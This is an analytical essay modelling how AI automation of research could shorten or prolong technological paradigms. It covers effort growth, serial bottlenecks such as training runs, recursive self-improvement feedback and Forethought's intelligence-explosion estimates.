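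Automation may shorten paradigms more than a single multiplier suggests, because it could also make research effort grow faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI systems' total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. They expect research effort to grow much faster once AI supplies a large share of it. If effort in the example started at its original level but grew at a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.05, the paradigm would last 8.3 years, which is shorter than with an immediate tenfold increase in effort.

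### The next paradigm

A successor usually begins with more researchers than its predecessor had. Suppose that it needs the same lifetime effort as the original paradigm and starts at the level of effort reached in year 40. Without automation, it lasts 12.5 years. If automation multiplies effort tenfold when the successor begins, it lasts 1.7 years. (If automation had begun with the original paradigm, that paradigm would have ended in year 10, when the field was still small, and the successor would last 6.6 years.)

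If each paradigm takes the same total effort, growing effort therefore makes successive paradigms shorter, even without automation. In the example they last 40, 12.5, 7.6 and 5.5 years. Finding such a sequence in the history of a technology would be evidence for the effort-based description, but extrapolating it to the effect of AI would also require knowing how fast effort had grown.

Lifetime effort may increase from one paradigm to the next, for instance because later approaches require more specialised knowledge. If each paradigm needed 7.4 times as much research as the one before, all of them would last 40 years even though yearly effort kept growing. Tenfold effort from the start of the successor would then shorten its lifetime to 9.9 years, compared with 1.7 years if lifetime effort stayed constant. Automation could therefore shorten paradigms considerably even if their lifetimes were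 steady in the past, because lifetime effort and yearly effort could have grown together.

### More researchers or faster ones

These calculations assume that twice as many researchers achieve twice as much, or that λ is 1. With λ at 0.5, tenfold effort raises the yearly contribution to progress only 3.2-fold. Effort growing at 5 per cent also contributes less, because its square root grows at only 2.5 per cent. The paradigm has to accumulate the same total of S^λ as before:

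T′ = 40·log(1 + (e − 1)/√10) = 17.4 years

With automation, the paradigm takes 276 times S₀ in researcher-years, more than twice as many as without it. When λ is below 1, a forecast that assumes each paradigm takes a constant number of researcher-years will underestimate how long automated paradigms last.

AI systems might avoid some of this loss by thinking faster instead of working in larger numbers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a model of AI progress by Davidson and Houlden, applies a λ of 0.6 to the number of AI researchers working in parallel, but not to their speed. In the 40-year example with λ at 0.5, ten times as many researchers would finish the paradigm in 17.4 years, while researchers who worked ten times as fast would finish it in 6.3 years. The 6.3-year figure assumes that everything else they need, including experimental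 results, also arrives ten times as fast.

### Two ways time can matter

The passage of time can contribute to progress or hold it back. A historical study could record either effect as a share of progress "due to time", but the two have very different consequences when effort increases.

Suppose that effort is steady, λ is 1, and a fifth of each year's improvement comes from an independent time trend. This trend adds to whatever the researchers achieve. If s is its share and effort increases by a factor of k, then:

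T′ = T/(s + (1 − s)·k)

With s = 0.2, a 40-year paradigm would last 4.9 years under ten times the effort. More effort would always shorten it further, so the time trend does not limit the acceleration.

Now suppose instead that a fifth of the paradigm's 40 years consists of steps that more effort cannot shorten, and that the rest of the work has to wait for them. Such steps are serial. The formula becomes Amdahl's law with calendar years in place of working hours:

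T′ = T·(s + (1 − s)/k)

With ten times the effort, the paradigm now lasts 11.2 years. Even unlimited effort would not shorten the 8 years of serial steps, so the paradigm can end at most five times as fast.

The table shows how long the 40-year paradigm lasts under each assumption.

| Assumption | k = 1.1 | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady effort | 36.4 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
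| Effort growing at 5 per cent | 38.4 | 28.7 | 9.9 | 1.2 |
| Effort growing at 5 per cent, λ = 0.5 | 38.8 | 31.8 | 17.4 | 6.3 |
| Steady effort, a fifth of progress from a time trend | 37.0 | 22.2 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| Steady effort, a fifth of the years serial | 37.1 | 24.0 | 11.2 | 8.3 |

At a multiplier of 1.1, the choice of assumption hardly changes the estimate of how long a paradigm lasts, but at 100 the estimates range from five months to more than eight years. The small effects of automation seen today are therefore weak evidence about which assumption is right.

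The wartime estimates of Lafond and colleagues do not measure the serial share. They attributed a third of the fall in labour hours to time, but their regression added the time trend to the effect of experience. If a third of research progress came from such a trend, tenfold effort would shorten a 40-year paradigm to 5.7 years. If instead a third of the years were serial, the paradigm would last 16 years. To measure the serial share, researchers would need to know which steps of a project had to wait for others and how long those steps took.

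### Training runs, long experiments and construction

In AI research, the steps most likely to be serial are training runs, weeks-long experiments, and the construction of chip factories and data centres. Additional researchers can plan a better training run, but they cannot study the finished model before the run ends.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts training time for a leading model at about three months and the gap between frontier releases at one to two years. Suppose a generation takes 18 months, including three months of training that nobody can shorten. Ten times the effort on everything else would cut the generation to 4.5 months, a fourfold speed-up, and unlimited effort could make it at most six times as fast. In practice, researchers keep improving the next model's software during training, so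 the limit would be higher.

However, when a better algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model, a company can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That reduction would shorten a 100-day run to about three and a half hours.

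Companies have generally preferred more capable models to shorter training runs. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect that preference to change if progress becomes so fast that a model is out of date soon after its training ends. In their example, a company could use a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to cut runs to a third of their length and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve capability. They conclude that the need to train new systems would probably delay rapid acceleration rather than prevent it.

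Forethought's retraining analysis estimates how much this compromise slows acceleration. Under its median assumptions, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, if retraining is ignored. Retraining requires a sixth doubling to make training runs half as long, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. The proportional delay is greater if acceleration would otherwise be extremely fast, since a pace that would have doubled after one software doubling would instead need two.

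The delay is also much larger if automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Forethought's simple spreadsheet model starts with fully automated research and software that doubles in about a month. Under one set of assumptions, the model's capabilities become infinite after 5 months without retraining, 10 months if the initial training run takes 30 days, and 16 months if it takes 100 days. These figures are useful for comparing delays, but not for predicting when real progress would reach a limit. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note.

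*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows mathematically why extra research cannot remove the delay. An improvement in AI can speed up further research only after developers have built it into a working successor. Burtsev defines a reproduction number, R, as the strength of this feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. However much research is done, their growth rate cannot exceed log R divided by the cycle length. If R is 2, a gain can grow at most 2-fold each year with a one-year cycle and 16-fold each year with a three-month cycle. This limit follows from the equations, which do not show what R or the effective delay is at any real company.

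Construction time is harder to shorten with better software. Cunningham and colleagues note that progress in algorithms has depended on growing amounts of compute, and that shortages of power or capital could limit this growth. If a paradigm's later improvements require larger machines, researchers may have to wait for those machines to be built. If existing machines are enough, construction no longer counts toward the serial share.

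Other fields also have serial steps. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that abundant AI labour would drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but they expect smaller gains in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. Regulation can also impose delays. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this rule may be part of the reason the meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Faster research would not shorten the notice period, but changing the rule would.

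We can allow for serial steps that become m times as fast while the rest of the work becomes k times as fast:

T′ = T·(s/m + (1 − s)/k)

With s at 0.2 and k at 10, making the serial steps three times as fast shortens the 40-year paradigm from 11.2 years to 5.9. At that point, speeding up the serial steps further would shorten the paradigm almost as much as speeding up all the other work by the same factor.

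### When research speeds itself up

The calculations so far assume that the multiplier stays constant once automation begins. In AI research it could rise during the paradigm, because better software lets the same computers do more research. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one automated researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two automated researchers.

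If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, successive doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates.

The toy model has no limit, but we can add one by assuming the paradigm is exhausted after ten doublings. The decelerating version then lasts 19 years and the accelerating version seven and a half months. If the laboratory had kept a single automated researcher throughout, the two versions would have lasted about 4,900 years and 19 years, respectively. Feedback therefore greatly shortens a paradigm even when it is too weak to make progress accelerate.

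Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson express the condition through the returns parameter, r. If λ is 1 and extra researchers never lack compute, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and five doublings take about 300 days. With r at 3, each takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and any number of doublings would take less than three months in total. The doublings cannot continue indefinitely, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits.

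### Davidson and Houlden's ceiling

Davidson and Houlden built such a limit into their model for Forethought. They start from AI that replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold, while compute stays constant. The model then takes random values from ranges for four inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
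|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in the pace of progress per doubling of parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A 900-fold increase in labour thus gives a median speed-up of only eightfold. Davidson and Houlden's formula implies a 15-fold speed-up, the product of 2.8 from the additional systems and 5.5 from their speed. They chose a lower figure to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements. With eight times as much effective research, the 40-year paradigm with growing effort would last 11.7 years. Mistaking the 900-fold increase in labour for an increase in effective research would give an estimate of less than two months.

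The median r of 1.2 depends on a series of judgements. Davidson and Houlden began with Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, then raised it to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then reduced it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit new scales of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen over time. Most of these adjustments are much larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1, the value that separates acceleration from deceleration.

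Even with r at 1.2, each doubling initially takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last, because the model allows for losses from parallel work and for fixed compute. As software improves, r falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, so progress starts to slow after about a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. Halfway there, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before. Very close to the ceiling, each takes several times as long as the one before.

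The location of the ceiling is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to automate all AI research will take 10²⁸ calculations, compared with an estimated 10²⁴ for a human brain's lifetime of learning. Matching the brain would therefore make training 10,000 times as efficient, though they allow for anything from 100 to a million times. They guess that software could then improve by another factor of 10,000 to 10 billion, because AI could learn from better data and would not share the brain's biological constraints. The total gain, 10⁶ to 10¹⁶, equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of tenfold a year. The 700-fold gain for GPT-2 is less than 10³, so the model extrapolates far beyond anything researchers have measured.

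The simulations give about a 60 per cent probability that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20 per cent probability that at least ten years would. Within four months, the probabilities are about 40 and 10 per cent. These are years of total AI progress at recent rates, half of which Davidson and Houlden attribute to growing compute. Because the model holds compute constant, software has to advance as much as it would in six years at recent rates to count as three years of progress.

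Adding retraining changes the results by no more than a few percentage points, partly because companies can lengthen training runs again when progress slows. In a version where AI takes over research gradually, the probability of ten years' progress in one year rises from 17 to 32 per cent, though this version also assumes higher returns and a more distant ceiling.

Forethought asks readers not to trust the exact numbers, and the probabilities capture uncertainty about the inputs much better than uncertainty about the model. Davidson and Houlden left out the possibilities that the current approach stops yielding progress soon after automation and that AI discovers a radically different one. The results therefore estimate how much progress could fit into a year, not how many paradigms would begin and end. A decade of progress compressed into a shorter period could use up most of one paradigm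 or span several short ones.

In Burtsev's equations, a burst of acceleration can also end within one paradigm. In the reference case, the difficulty of further progress is 2/(1 − x), where x is the fraction of the distance to the limit already covered. If the feedback had a constant strength of 5, it would stop amplifying gains when difficulty also reached 5, at x = 0.6, well before the paradigm was exhausted. Burtsev adds that a major scientific or architectural advance could move the limit, and the same feedback could then resume.

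### Could AI keep a flawed paradigm alive?

AI might also make a paradigm last longer by making it more useful without correcting what is wrong with it. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of Earth-centred astronomy. When planets strayed from their predicted paths, astronomers added small circles called epicycles to the orbits. The predictions became very accurate, so accuracy alone could not show that the Sun-centred theory was better. Its advantage was a much simpler explanation.

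Machine learning is especially good at prediction, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear that it will produce the equivalent of epicycles in many fields. They cite an experiment by Vafa and others in which an AI model trained on 10 million planetary orbits predicted orbits very well without learning the law of gravity. Researchers who can get good predictions from a wrong theory have less reason to look for a better one.

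They also cite a study of six scientific fields by Hao and others, which found that papers using AI were more likely to solve known problems within existing paradigms than to raise new ones. According to The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system*, the study was published under a title stating that AI tools "contract science's focus". The finding is relevant to how researchers now use AI, but it may partly reflect which problems suit AI, since established problems tend to have more data.

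Narayanan and Kapoor connect this with the crowding that Chu and Evans found in large fields. The yearly number of scientific papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures suggest that the pace of real progress stayed level or fell. If scientists' limited attention holds back new ideas, AI that helps everyone write more papers will make the problem worse. In the conversion formula, k would rise for papers but not for the effort that moves a paradigm towards its end.

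AI could also end a line of research too early. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how mathematicians left the theory of foliations, a branch of geometry, after William Thurston proved its most important theorems. Thurston thought many interesting and approachable questions remained, but the leading results were hard to understand, and newcomers could expect little credit for explaining them. If AI solved a field's most prominent problems, people might likewise abandon the field long before its ideas ran out.

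A commenter on the essay objects that it discusses AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the predictions it disputes are about far more capable future systems. The objection is fair and limits the essay's scope. Systems that could form and compare theories might notice that an accurate model was needlessly complicated. Narayanan and Kapoor think such systems would require radical changes in how AI models the world, and they see little incentive for companies to make those changes. Their case is also stronger for science than for industry, because they accept that companies, whose customers can go elsewhere, have good reasons to find and fix errors.

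Automated researchers need not work on the established approach. Eth and Davidson suggest that if a shortage of compute held back machine learning, automated researchers might turn to a paradigm that needed fewer experiments, perhaps one of designing AI systems explicitly instead of training them. They offer this as a possibility, without evidence that such a paradigm would work. But a compute shortage would plausibly give researchers a reason to look for one, and cheap research labour would make it easier to explore approaches too unpromising to justify a human career.

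Whether the extra research effort from AI brings a rival paradigm sooner depends on how much the rival's share of research falls. Suppose a field has a thousand researchers, 5 per cent of whom work on a rival approach that needs 2,000 researcher-years to replace the established one. Without AI, the rival takes 40 years. If automation multiplies all research tenfold but cuts the rival's share to 2 per cent, the rival takes 10 years. If automation only doubles research and the share still falls to 2 per cent, the rival takes 50 years, so the established paradigm lasts a decade longer than it would have without AI.
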